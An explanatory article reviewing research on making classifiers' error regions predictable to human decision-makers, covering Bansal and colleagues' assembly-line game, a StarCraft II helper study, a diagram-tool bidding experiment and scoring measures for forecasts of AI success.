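# Training models so that users can predict where they fail

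## Error regions and how people rely on a model

Many machine-learning models are used to advise people who make the final decision. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) predicts whether a hospital patient will return within 30 days or whether a borrower will default, and a doctor or loan officer decides what to do. The quality of those decisions depends partly on how many mistakes the model makes and partly on whether the person catches them. Mistakes are much easier to catch when they fall together on a recognisable kind of case. A doctor who knows that the classifier goes wrong on one group of patients can decide for herself about that group and take the advice for everyone else. If the same number of mistakes followed no pattern, she would have to check every case or accept all the advice unchecked. Some researchers have therefore proposed training models to fail predictably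 as well as to be accurate, and a few have tried it.

### The advice cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They study what they call AI-advised human decision making, in which the model recommends and a person decides. Their running example is a doctor who must choose whether to place a patient in a special outpatient programme after discharge. The programme is costly, and a classifier recommends for or against it. The work goes round in a cycle:

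1. An input *x* arrives, here a patient about to go home.
2. The model suggests an action *h*(*x*), which may be mistaken.
3. The person accepts the suggestion or overrides it, that is, rejects it and decides by other means.
4. A reward follows. It depends on the decision, on the best action (which the person could not see when choosing) and on costs such as time spent.

Team performance is the total reward over many rounds. The feedback in step 4 also lets the person learn when to trust the model, but its quality varies a lot from one job to another. If the doctor keeps a patient out of the programme, she finds out within a month whether the patient came back. But if she puts the patient in and the patient stays well, she cannot tell whether the programme worked or the patient never needed it.

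### The error region and the user's picture of it

For a model *h*, Bansal and colleagues define a function *f* that takes an input together with the model's output and returns true if the output is the correct action and false if it is not:

*f* : (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

A model's "error boundary" is a function *f* that returns true for inputs the model gets right and false for inputs it gets wrong. The error region is the set of inputs for which *f* returns false. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) uses the older term, "error boundary", for the "regions where it errs".

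The error region is the set of cases where the classifier's recommendation differs from the correct action. It is different from the decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends the programme from those for whom it does not. Anyone can draw the decision boundary by running the classifier, without knowing what later happened to the patients, but drawing the error region also requires knowing the correct action for each patient. The error region usually includes patients on both sides of the boundary, some whom the classifier enrols without need and others whom it wrongly sends home.

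A model's decision boundary can be simple while its error region is complicated, or the reverse. A classifier that recommends the programme for everybody over 70 has a boundary that fits in one sentence, but its errors are all the sturdy people over 70 and all the frail people under 70, who are hard to describe briefly. Conversely, a neural network with a very complicated boundary might fail only on patients with kidney disease. An account of how a model works therefore need not help anyone foresee its failures, a complaint that Bansal and colleagues also make about some machine-generated explanations.

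The person meanwhile carries around an idea of where the model can be trusted. In the same notation this mental model is

*m* : *x*′ → {T, F}

where T means that the person trusts the model to get the input right. The prime matters. It marks the human-visible features, the properties of the case that the person can see, and these may differ from the ones the model uses. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may draw on recent trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at. A fuller definition could let *m* return a probability, or take in the model's output and stated confidence. The simple version is enough to name what can happen in a single round:

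| | Model is right (*f* = T) | Model is wrong (*f* = F) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts it (*m* = T)** | Right accept | Wrong accept |
| **Person does not (*m* = F)** | Needless override | Right override |

The team performs worse where *m* and *f* disagree. Suppose the classifier errs only on older patients with high blood pressure. If a doctor distrusts it on all older patients, her mental model is too general, and she will needlessly override it on those with normal blood pressure. If she distrusts it only on older men with high blood pressure, her model is too narrow (over-fitted), and she will accept wrong advice about older women with high blood pressure. These mistakes seldom do equal harm, since a needless override may waste ten minutes, while accepting wrong advice may send a sick person home.

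The table doesn't show that overriding a wrong recommendation helps only if the person's own judgement, or whatever else she turns to, does better than the model on that case. It also leaves out partial reliance, which is often what happens in practice, as when a recommendation shifts a doctor's opinion without settling it. Bansal and colleagues deliberately treated reliance as all-or-nothing and left partial reliance to later work.

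### What makes an error region easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of the error region and one of the task.

Parsimony is how short a description of the error region can be. They measure it by writing the region as a logical formula, a list of alternatives each made up of conditions joined by "and". Their hypothetical readmission classifier gives wrong recommendations for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure:

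(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

That makes two alternatives with two conditions each. A classifier that failed only on young patients with low pressure would need one alternative and two conditions, so its error region is more parsimonious. The length of the description doesn't determine the size of the region, since "older patients" is a single condition but may cover most of a ward.

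Real error regions can take any shape. Bansal and colleagues chose this type of formula so that they could vary complexity in controlled experiments. The number of conditions needed to describe a region also depends on the concepts a person knows. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a doctor might summarize the four conditions above as one: the classifier fails when the patient's blood pressure is typical for their age. A region that is parsimonious to a cardiologist may therefore seem arbitrary to a layman.

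Errors are stochastic when the description of the error region does not cleanly separate them from successes. A classifier that always fails on young patients with low blood pressure, and never on anyone else, has no stochastic errors. If it fails on only 90% of those patients, the region is stochastic. The doctor may still do best to override the classifier for the whole group, but one in ten of those overrides will be unnecessary. If errors also occur outside the group, she will accept some wrong predictions too, unless she ignores the model altogether. Stochastic errors also slow learning, because a single success inside the suspected group is then only weak evidence against the doctor's rule, whereas with a clean region it would prove the rule wrong.

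Bansal and colleagues trace stochastic errors to three sources:

- **Generalisation.** Developers often prefer a simpler model that gives up some cases near its decision boundary, so as not to fit quirks of the training data. The cases given up may share nothing that a user would notice.
- **Features the user cannot see.** Two patients may look identical to the doctor and differ in a laboratory trend that the classifier uses. It is right about one and wrong about the other, and from where she stands there is no reason why.
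- **Chance in the outcome.** Of two patients alike in every recorded respect, one may slip on the stairs and come back while the other does not. Missing data and poorly understood interactions between features have much the same effect.

Each calls for a different remedy. A developer can choose a different model, or show the doctor the missing trend, but can do nothing about the stairs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field of its own, offers a way to measure that last limit. It defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach when it forecasts whether a system will succeed, given set limits on computing power, data or memory. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is always "70%", and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, however much computing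 power, data or memory the predictor has.

The budget in this definition also shows how the two properties overlap. An error region that takes fifty conditions to describe is perfectly regular to a computer with enough data, but most of it looks random to a doctor who can keep three conditions in mind. A developer can also trade one property for the other, since Bansal and colleagues note that making an error region more parsimonious might make it more stochastic.

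Task dimensionality is the number of features that define each case in the task. Every added feature gives the user more places to look for errors. With three yes-or-no features, there are 12 possible error regions made of two joined conditions. With ten features there are 180, or over 16,000 if an error region can consist of two such regions as alternatives. A feature that makes the classifier slightly more accurate may therefore still do harm if it makes the classifier's failures harder for doctors to identify. The experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran with paid online workers support the expected effects of all three properties, though the workers played an abstract game that was very different from hospital work.

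### Accuracy, calibration and foreseeable error

A developer may want a model to be right more often, to attach well-calibrated confidence to its answers, or to make its errors where users can predict them. Developers can easily mistake progress on one of these goals for progress on the others.

A model's average accuracy does not show where its errors occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One fails as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger in either needs to check only one condition before setting out. Two more depend on both conditions together. For the last two, neither condition helps much in predicting failure. A passenger who knew only the average would have no reason to prefer any of the six.

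Replacing a model with a more accurate one can leave a user worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. A doctor has worked for a year with a readmission classifier that is 95% accurate, and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she keeps accepting its advice about them.

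Predictability alone is not enough, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Users want a large set of conditions in which the system works and they can reliably predict that it will. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls these conditions the "validity envelope", within which a system with serious weaknesses may still be useful.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, then 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of readmission are readmitted. A classifier can be calibrated without showing anyone where its errors are. If it is right about 80% of patients and reports 80% confidence for each of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't tell which predictions to check. Better models vary their confidence from case to case, which helps, but users see that confidence only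 with the answer. Someone who knows the error region can decide in advance whether to ask the model.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, started from experimental evidence that in some settings people decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. They proved that a perfectly calibrated classifier can make it impossible for a sensible user to reach the best decisions. By "sensible" they mean a user who never becomes less inclined to act when the classifier's confidence, or her own, goes up. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Each cell gives the share of patients who are readmitted, and all four groups are equally large.

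| | Classifier says 40% | Classifier says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor thinks readmission unlikely** | 40% | 30% |
| **Doctor thinks readmission likely** | 40% | 90% |

The average readmission rate in each column matches the classifier's prediction, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's hunches are also sound, since 35% of the patients in her "unlikely" row are readmitted, compared with 65% in the other. Suppose the programme is worth its cost for patients with more than a one-in-three chance of readmission. In the top row, she should then enrol the patients rated 40% and leave out those rated 60%, which a doctor who treats a higher rating as a stronger reason to enrol will never do.

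Such cases cannot occur when the two confidences have what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call alignment, meaning that the true chance of the outcome never falls as either confidence rises. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how much alignment helps someone who has to learn from feedback when to follow the model. They measured regret, the total loss over *T* decisions compared with the best policy. Without alignment, no learner can guarantee an expected regret that grows more slowly than √(|H|·|B|·*T*), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the model use. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps expected regret to the order of √(|H|·*T* log *T*), which does not depend on the number of levels the model uses. The learner here is an algorithm, which they also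 ran on data from two studies with human subjects, so the result concerns how hard the problem is and is only indirect evidence of how fast people learn.

### The jagged frontier

People often have little except their own sense of difficulty to help them judge where a general-purpose language model will fail. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, called the limit of a model's abilities jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. Their study, first released as a working paper in September 2023 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026), gave realistic tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom worked with OpenAI's GPT-4, then new. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more of the work, 25.1% faster and to a higher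 standard. On a task chosen to lie outside those abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

Later authors use "jagged" more broadly, for any system that fails on things people find easy and succeeds on things they find hard. A system that is jagged in this sense can still fail predictably. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot write a sentence, yet people rely on it without hesitation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the frontier's alignment, which is how well it matches what a user expected, from its clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the tool can do.

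## Experiments on how people learn where a model fails

People usually learn where a tool fails by using it and suffering the consequences of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions with CAJA, a web game in which online workers label objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI system named Marvin. Most of the direct evidence that the shape of an error region affects users comes from this game.

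### The assembly-line game

In each round, the worker has to decide whether a box-like object is defective, and Marvin suggests a label. The worker can see a few of the object's properties, such as its shape, colour and size, but not its contents, while Marvin has data on all of them. The worker then presses either "Accept", which submits Marvin's label, or "Compute", which always produces the correct one. Compute represents doing the job by hand, and it earns nothing, to account for the worker's time.

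| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | gain 4 cents | lose 16 cents |
| **Compute** | 0 | 0 |

To imitate high-stakes work, Bansal and colleagues made a wrong accept cost four times what a right one earns. Accepting therefore pays, on average, only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right about the object in question. When they used the same game to study model updates, Marvin began with an accuracy of exactly 80%. A worker who accepted everything or computed everything could then expect to earn nothing, so the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin was likely to get wrong.

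Workers could not become good at spotting defects themselves, because the game generated the correct labels at random. Bansal and colleagues wanted to observe only how people learn about the adviser. They argued that the results of a test with practising professionals might largely reflect how much experience each one had.

Marvin's errors followed a rule about the visible properties, for instance that it mislabels every object that is red and square. Some properties are more noticeable than others, so workers in the same condition got different rules of the same form, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another. Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned about $20 an hour on average. Bansal and colleagues excluded the bottom quarter of performers to filter out people who were not really trying.

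### How one worker learned the rule

Bansal and colleagues found that workers did learn. They compared workers' earnings in each round with those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's error region from the start, and the gap narrowed as the game went on. The gap was widest when Marvin was wrong in early rounds. Workers had no reason yet to doubt its advice, and each mistake cost them 16 cents.

One worker's log shows how she learned when to override Marvin. She could see three properties of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She still lost money on small blue circles several times before she learned to override Marvin on those too. Then she accepted Marvin's advice on a small red circle and lost money again. After that, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and made the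 best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

Forty-five rounds is a long time to learn a two-word rule. If each property has two possible values, there are only eight kinds of object, and Marvin was wrong about two of them. The worker seems to have learned those two separately and only later noticed that colour made no difference. But Bansal and colleagues inferred her reasoning from her clicks, which would also fit someone who never formed a rule and just remembered which objects had cost her money.

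*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* notes that Bansal and colleagues tracked how learning progressed but did not test models of the mental process behind it. In the paper's own experiment, automation classified vessels and made errors unrelated to any feature of the vessel, so participants could learn how often it failed but not where. Whether people learn rules or remember cases matters for training a model to fail predictably. People who learn rules benefit when the error region has a short description, while people who remember individual cases benefit when it contains few kinds of case.

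### Longer rules, more features and noisier errors

To test parsimony, Bansal and colleagues compared an error region defined by one rule with two conditions, such as "red and square", with a region defined by two such rules, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Workers earned more when there was only one rule.

With the number of visible features held fixed, workers earned more when a single rule had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues explain this by saying that the errors become more specific. Adding either a condition or a rule reduces parsimony by their definition, but adding a rule lowered workers' earnings, so parsimony did not predict earnings consistently.

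Workers generally earned less when they could see more features of each object, even though most of the added features had nothing to do with Marvin's errors.

Bansal and colleagues then made the errors stochastic by varying how often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the rule and how often it failed on the rest.

| Failure rate on objects that fit the rule | Failure rate on all other objects | What happened |
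|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Correct choices became more common over time |
| 85% | 0% | Correct choices became more common over time |
| 70% | 0% | Correct choices became more common, but workers found it harder to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly any improvement; correct choices stayed near 50% |

In the first three settings, Marvin was always right outside the region, and the share of workers choosing correctly rose towards 100%. In the last setting, Marvin made errors both inside and outside the region, and workers barely improved.

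That last setting is probably the closest to ordinary practice, because few real classifiers make mistakes only within one region. It is also quite a bit easier than ordinary practice, since Marvin was more than five times as likely to fail inside the region as outside it. Workers still had great trouble finding the region.

The evidence on the 70% setting is harder to interpret. In some rounds, Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers accepted its advice. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise had damaged trust. But a worker who knows the rule should override Marvin on every object that fits it, even though Marvin is right on 30% of them. Workers who rejected Marvin's advice in some of those rounds may therefore have learned the rule well and been playing sensibly.

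### Did Marvin stay equally accurate?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance. To support that claim, their experiments would have to change the shape of the error region but keep the number of errors the same. This is difficult because a region defined by two rules usually covers more objects than a region defined by one, and adding a condition to a rule makes the rule cover fewer.

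A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose every feature has two possible values and all combinations are equally common. The third column gives the average earnings of a worker who knows Marvin's error rule perfectly, and the last column gives those of a worker who has learned nothing and accepts all the advice.

| Objects that Marvin gets wrong | Marvin's accuracy | Knows the rule (cents per round) | Accepts everything (cents per round) |
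|---|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 50% | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Red squares | 75% | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Small red squares | 87.5% | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Red squares and small circles | 50% | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 85% of red squares | 78.75% | 3.0 | −0.25 |
| 70% of red squares | 82.5% | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| 85% of red squares, 15% of everything else | 67.5% | 0.75 | −2.5 |

Under these assumptions, a second rule lowers even a perfectly informed worker's earnings from 3 cents to 2, so workers would earn less with two rules even if two rules were no harder to learn. Longer rules would raise earnings even if nobody learned anything, because Marvin would make fewer mistakes. That could explain the surprising finding that extra conditions helped.

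Bansal and colleagues may have corrected for this. CAJA lets an experimenter set Marvin's accuracy separately, and in the update experiment Marvin started at 80% accuracy with a two-condition rule, where the simple calculation gives 75%. But they do not report Marvin's accuracy for each experimental condition in the parsimony experiments, so readers cannot check whether they made this correction.

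Holding Marvin's accuracy constant would remove one problem, but workers could still see the same failure more often under a shorter rule. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time under either of two rules, and workers see three features of each object. If it fails only on small red squares, that one kind of object appears in about one round in five. If it fails on red squares and small circles, the errors are spread over four kinds of object, each appearing in about one round in twenty. A worker who only remembers which objects cost her money will do much better with the first rule. A developer could make use of that advantage, but it would come from seeing the same failure often, not from the rule being shorter.

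The accuracy problem does not affect the result on visible features, because Marvin's accuracy stays the same when the experimenter adds a feature. Red squares make up a quarter of all objects however many other features the worker can see. This comparison gives the clearest evidence in the 2019 experiments that people can do worse with an equally accurate adviser.

The noise experiments fall in between. When errors occur only inside the region, a worker who knows the rule earns 3 cents a round at all three noise levels, and Marvin becomes more accurate as the noise increases. If workers still had more trouble in the noisier settings, lower accuracy was not the cause. When errors occur both inside and outside the region, accepting Marvin's advice outside it earns 1 cent on average instead of 4, and always risks losing 16. A cautious worker might well prefer to compute even if she knew the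 rule. The flat line near 50% could therefore reflect caution as well as failure to learn, although a worker who knew the rule and acted on it would have chosen correctly about 85% of the time, even judged with hindsight.

Other researchers have varied accuracy and predictability separately. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes an experiment in which a model identified letters with either 60% or 90% accuracy. In some blocks of trials it was more accurate on one target letter than on the other, and in others it was equally accurate on both. The experiment measured electrical brain responses to the model's errors rather than earnings or decisions, but the same design would suit the assembly-line game.

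The samples were also small. If Bansal and colleagues discarded the bottom quarter within each condition, only about 19 workers remained in each. Because they discarded people for low scores, they may have removed honest workers who could not find the rule along with those clicking at random. That would make learning look easier than it was. They present most effects only as graphs, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

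The workers also brought no knowledge of their own. A doctor starts with ideas about which patients are difficult, and these could help or mislead her as she looks for a classifier's error region. She has no Compute button, so knowing where the classifier fails is less useful to her than it was to the workers.

### Planted failures in a strategy game

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with people who did know their task. The study was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Participants had spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft II, a military strategy video game, and the study used a small custom version of it. They defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemy creatures. They could command both groups themselves or hand one over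 to an AI helper. Their score depended on how many marines survived and how much damage the base's supply depot took.

The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in certain situations, where it stopped attacking and walked its marines towards the enemy. Each failure depended on some mix of the position, health and number of the units on the map. For example, one occurred whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The helper performed badly in about a third of the waves, so players had good reason to learn when to use it.

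Participants played without the helper, then with it, and then with it again after receiving explanations of its behaviour. The explanations came with replays of past games and showed which features of the situation, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map, had led to each action. An experimenter guided each participant through the explanations and had the participant read them aloud.

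After this instruction, players understood the helper better and scored higher. They made better decisions about when to use it, and they also found ways to prevent its failures. A player who knew about the bottom left quarter could position her own marines to draw enemies out of it, and the helper would then fight normally. Druce and colleagues often saw players do this. In the assembly-line game, by contrast, workers could only accept or reject advice about each object that arrived. Users who can influence the situation gain more from knowing the error region, because they can steer the model away from it and continue to use its help.

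Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in players' understanding or scores before the players were given explanations. Workers in the 2019 experiments did learn from their winnings and losses alone, but they saw what their choice had earned after each object in the assembly-line game, while a lost wave in StarCraft II could have many causes. The planted rules also involved things that players would hardly think to check, such as whether they had an odd number of marines. The rule "enemy in the bottom left and an odd number of marines" has two conditions, like "small and circle", but a short description of an error region does not help much if it mentions features that people ignore.

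The study is weaker evidence about the effect of the explanations. Players received them only after they had played with the helper, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Druce and colleagues also don't report the number of participants or any test statistics in this paper, which summarises lessons from the programme.

Participants' experience of the game sometimes interfered with their learning. Computer opponents in commercial games nearly always perform as players expect, and some participants called the helper terrible after seeing a few failures and became reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because, they said, no human would fail like that. Several explained the helper's behaviour by giving it feelings, such as being scared of the big enemies. Druce and colleagues found these mistaken ideas surprisingly persistent. Bansal and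 colleagues had avoided this kind of interference by choosing a task in which nobody could have any expertise.

Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable AI system may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one. This is similar to the argument for training models to have simple error regions. Their study did not test the suggestion, because every participant worked with a sabotaged helper and none worked with a weaker but more consistent one.

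### Errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones

Few experiments have compared different patterns of AI error (*Navigating AI Errors*, Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting, 2026). Anthis and colleagues compared some in a generative tool. Some of the StarCraft players had rejected failures that no human would make, and Anthis and colleagues expected ordinary users to react similarly. Earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate when it gets easy items wrong. The researchers therefore predicted that a tool that failed on easy tasks would put people off more than one that failed equally often on hard tasks.

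In one experiment, 577 adults in the United States watched an AI tool draw diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw ten attempts, guessed before each one whether the tool would succeed, and earned 10 cents for every correct guess. The diagrams ranged from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

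Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with each successful diagram earning them 50 cents. For each new diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the tool. Their bid affected whether they bought the chance but not how much they paid, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. Nobody saw the results of their own attempts until the end, so the bids reflected what people had learned from watching.

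People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant in one-sided tests, but they were small. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had seen would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had some reason not to follow the observed rates closely, since they were about to write their own instructions for different diagrams.

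Bids were similar whether the errors were on easy tasks (an average of $0.23) or hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The gap was no wider after several errors than after one.

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether moving errors to easy tasks was at least as bad as adding two more errors on hard tasks, within a margin of 5 cents. The data supported this for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three. The positive result is weak evidence because two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents overall, so a tool could pass a test with a 5-cent margin even if people did not care which tasks it failed on.

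There were some signs that errors on easy tasks bothered people. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be before and after the experiment, and errors on easy tasks lowered these ratings significantly more than errors on hard tasks. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks, but people who followed the subject more closely did not. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the first group had weaker expectations of what AI can do, and so may have judged the tool more as they would judge a person.

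Anthis and colleagues explain the overall result by distinguishing alignment (how well the frontier matches users' expectations) from clarity (how certain users are about where the frontier lies). A tool that fails to draw a row of three boxes but draws elaborate networks perfectly is badly misaligned, but its frontier is clear to anyone who has noticed the pattern. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because people need fewer examples to confirm what they already expect. Even when the frontier is misaligned, people can reach clarity through long experience, or quickly if the pattern is easy to notice.

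In this experiment, the pattern of errors was easy to notice in both groups. Anyone can see how complicated a diagram is, and Anthis and colleagues showed participants the ten attempts roughly in order of difficulty to make patterns easier to detect. The two groups therefore differed in how well the errors matched expectations, but probably not in how easy the errors were to learn. The small difference in bids suggests that people will tolerate a strange pattern of errors when it is easy to notice. The experiment didn't test how they would react to one that is hard to notice.

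The main hypotheses concerned average bids, which could not have shown whether people had learned the pattern. The new diagrams included two easy ones, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones. A participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low on the easy ones and high on the hard ones, and one who had learned the opposite should do the reverse, but their average bids could be the same. Comparing each person's bids on easy and hard diagrams would reveal more, as would the guesses participants made while watching.

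Anthis and colleagues propose a further experiment that would directly vary how clear the error pattern is. The tool's errors could depend on something few people would notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or they could be random. Some participants could also receive a description of the error pattern. Combining these variations with easy and hard tasks would separate the effect of a surprising pattern from that of an obscure one. Anthis and colleagues expect obscurity to reduce reliance on the tool more than surprise does.

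## Measuring how well people predict success and failure

Researchers measure how well people know where a system fails by asking them to forecast its successes and failures, then scoring the forecasts. They measure this separately because what people earn or bid in an experiment also depends on their caution and their own skill. The result can depend heavily on when researchers ask for the forecasts and how they score them.

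### Predicting, judging and betting

The most direct method is to show people a question and, before they see the system's answer, ask how likely it is to be correct. Users make the same judgment when they decide whether to ask the system at all. The method leaves out anything they might notice when they read the answer, such as a sum that doesn't add up, so someone who predicts badly may still use the system safely if they check its work.

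Forecasting can also be hard to separate from doing the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether language models could forecast their own success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. It excluded models that reason at length before replying, because such a model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then present a result it already had as a forecast.

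People can instead judge an answer after seeing it, as they did in Lexin Zhou and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* study of language models' errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people recruited online also rated the accuracy of a language model's answers. Such judgements depend on knowledge of the subject as well as knowledge of the system. For example, one question in the 2026 study was whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. Someone who knows that they can't will spot a wrong answer without knowing anything about the system that wrote it, while someone who doesn't know has little to go on except how convincing the answer sounds.

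A researcher could separate the two by collecting forecasts both with and without the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses language models as forecasters in both cases. One prompt contains only the question and the name of the model that will answer it, and another contains the question and the answer. The same comparison would work with people.

Researchers can also have people bet. Accepting or rejecting advice in the assembly-line game was a bet, but it only showed whether a worker thought Marvin's chance of being right was above or below 80%. The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected measured more precisely how much people valued a tool, but didn't show which tasks they expected it to fail.

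Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, paid participants for forecasts using a "binarized scoring rule". In its usual form, the participant states a probability, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins a fixed prize if the squared error of her forecast is below that number. Her chance of winning is then one minus her squared error, so she does best by stating her true belief, even if she dislikes risk. Because the rule is complicated and earlier research had found that it could lead people to adopt misguided strategies, Dreyfuss and Raux described it in intuitive terms and put the details behind a button.

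### The base-rate trap

An experiment that reports only the share of correct predictions can make someone look like an expert even if she catches none of a system's errors. For example, if the system is right 95% of the time, someone who always predicts that it will be right makes correct predictions 95% of the time.

Asking for probabilities helps, but not as much as one might expect. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

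BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast for case *i*, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the system is right 95% of the time, someone who always says 95% scores 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, which looks excellent even though she can't tell which cases will fail.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with someone who knows only the system's average success rate *r*:

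Skill = 1 − BS / (*r*(1 − *r*))

Perfect forecasts score 1, always forecasting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula (Winkler, 1994) that also gives 1 and 0 in those two cases.

Another common measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, however accurate the system is.

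An invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. A system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Forty of the errors fall in a recognisable group of 100 cases, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 900. In the second column, any forecast above 50% counts as predicting success. The last column uses the payoffs of the assembly-line game and assumes the forecaster accepts the system's output whenever her forecast is above 80%.

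| Forecasts | Correct yes/no predictions | Brier score | Skill | AUROC | Cents per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every case | 95% | 0.050 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 95% for every case | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 60% in the group, 98.9% elsewhere | 95% | 0.034 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| 0% in the group, 100% elsewhere | 93% | 0.070 | −0.47 | 0.87 | 3.4 |

The forecasters in the last two rows both know where most of the errors are. Scoring yes/no predictions doesn't reward either of them for this, because the system is usually right even within the group. The forecaster who treats the group as hopeless gets the worst Brier score in the table but earns as much as the best forecaster, because she makes the same decisions. She would lose money through her overconfidence only if the payoffs changed, for example if accepting a wrong answer cost no more than accepting a right one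 earned.

Researchers should report calibration separately from the ability to tell successes from failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model overestimated its overall success rate on the programming tasks, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

### Beliefs about an AI's abilities

Scores show how good people's forecasts are but not what ideas lie behind them. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tried to recover those ideas with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the number of questions that person *i* gets right in problem set *j* depends on ability minus difficulty:

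*x*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

The function *f* turns the difference into a score, with some random noise. Kelly and colleagues added two more equations of the same form. One describes the score a person thinks she got, which depends on how able she believes she is and how difficult she believes the questions were for her. The other describes the score she thinks another person or an AI got, which depends on the same two beliefs about that person or AI. A statistical procedure estimates these beliefs from the scores people guess, since nobody states them directly.

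The data came from 203 online workers who each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". They had seen the questions but not the other party's answers. Two-thirds of the workers then learned the true scores. Kelly and colleagues picked language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human counterparts, so any difference between the estimates for AI and for other people had to come from what the workers believed about AI.

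The workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback narrowed this difference, mostly within the first four to six sets, but after all 16 sets workers still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

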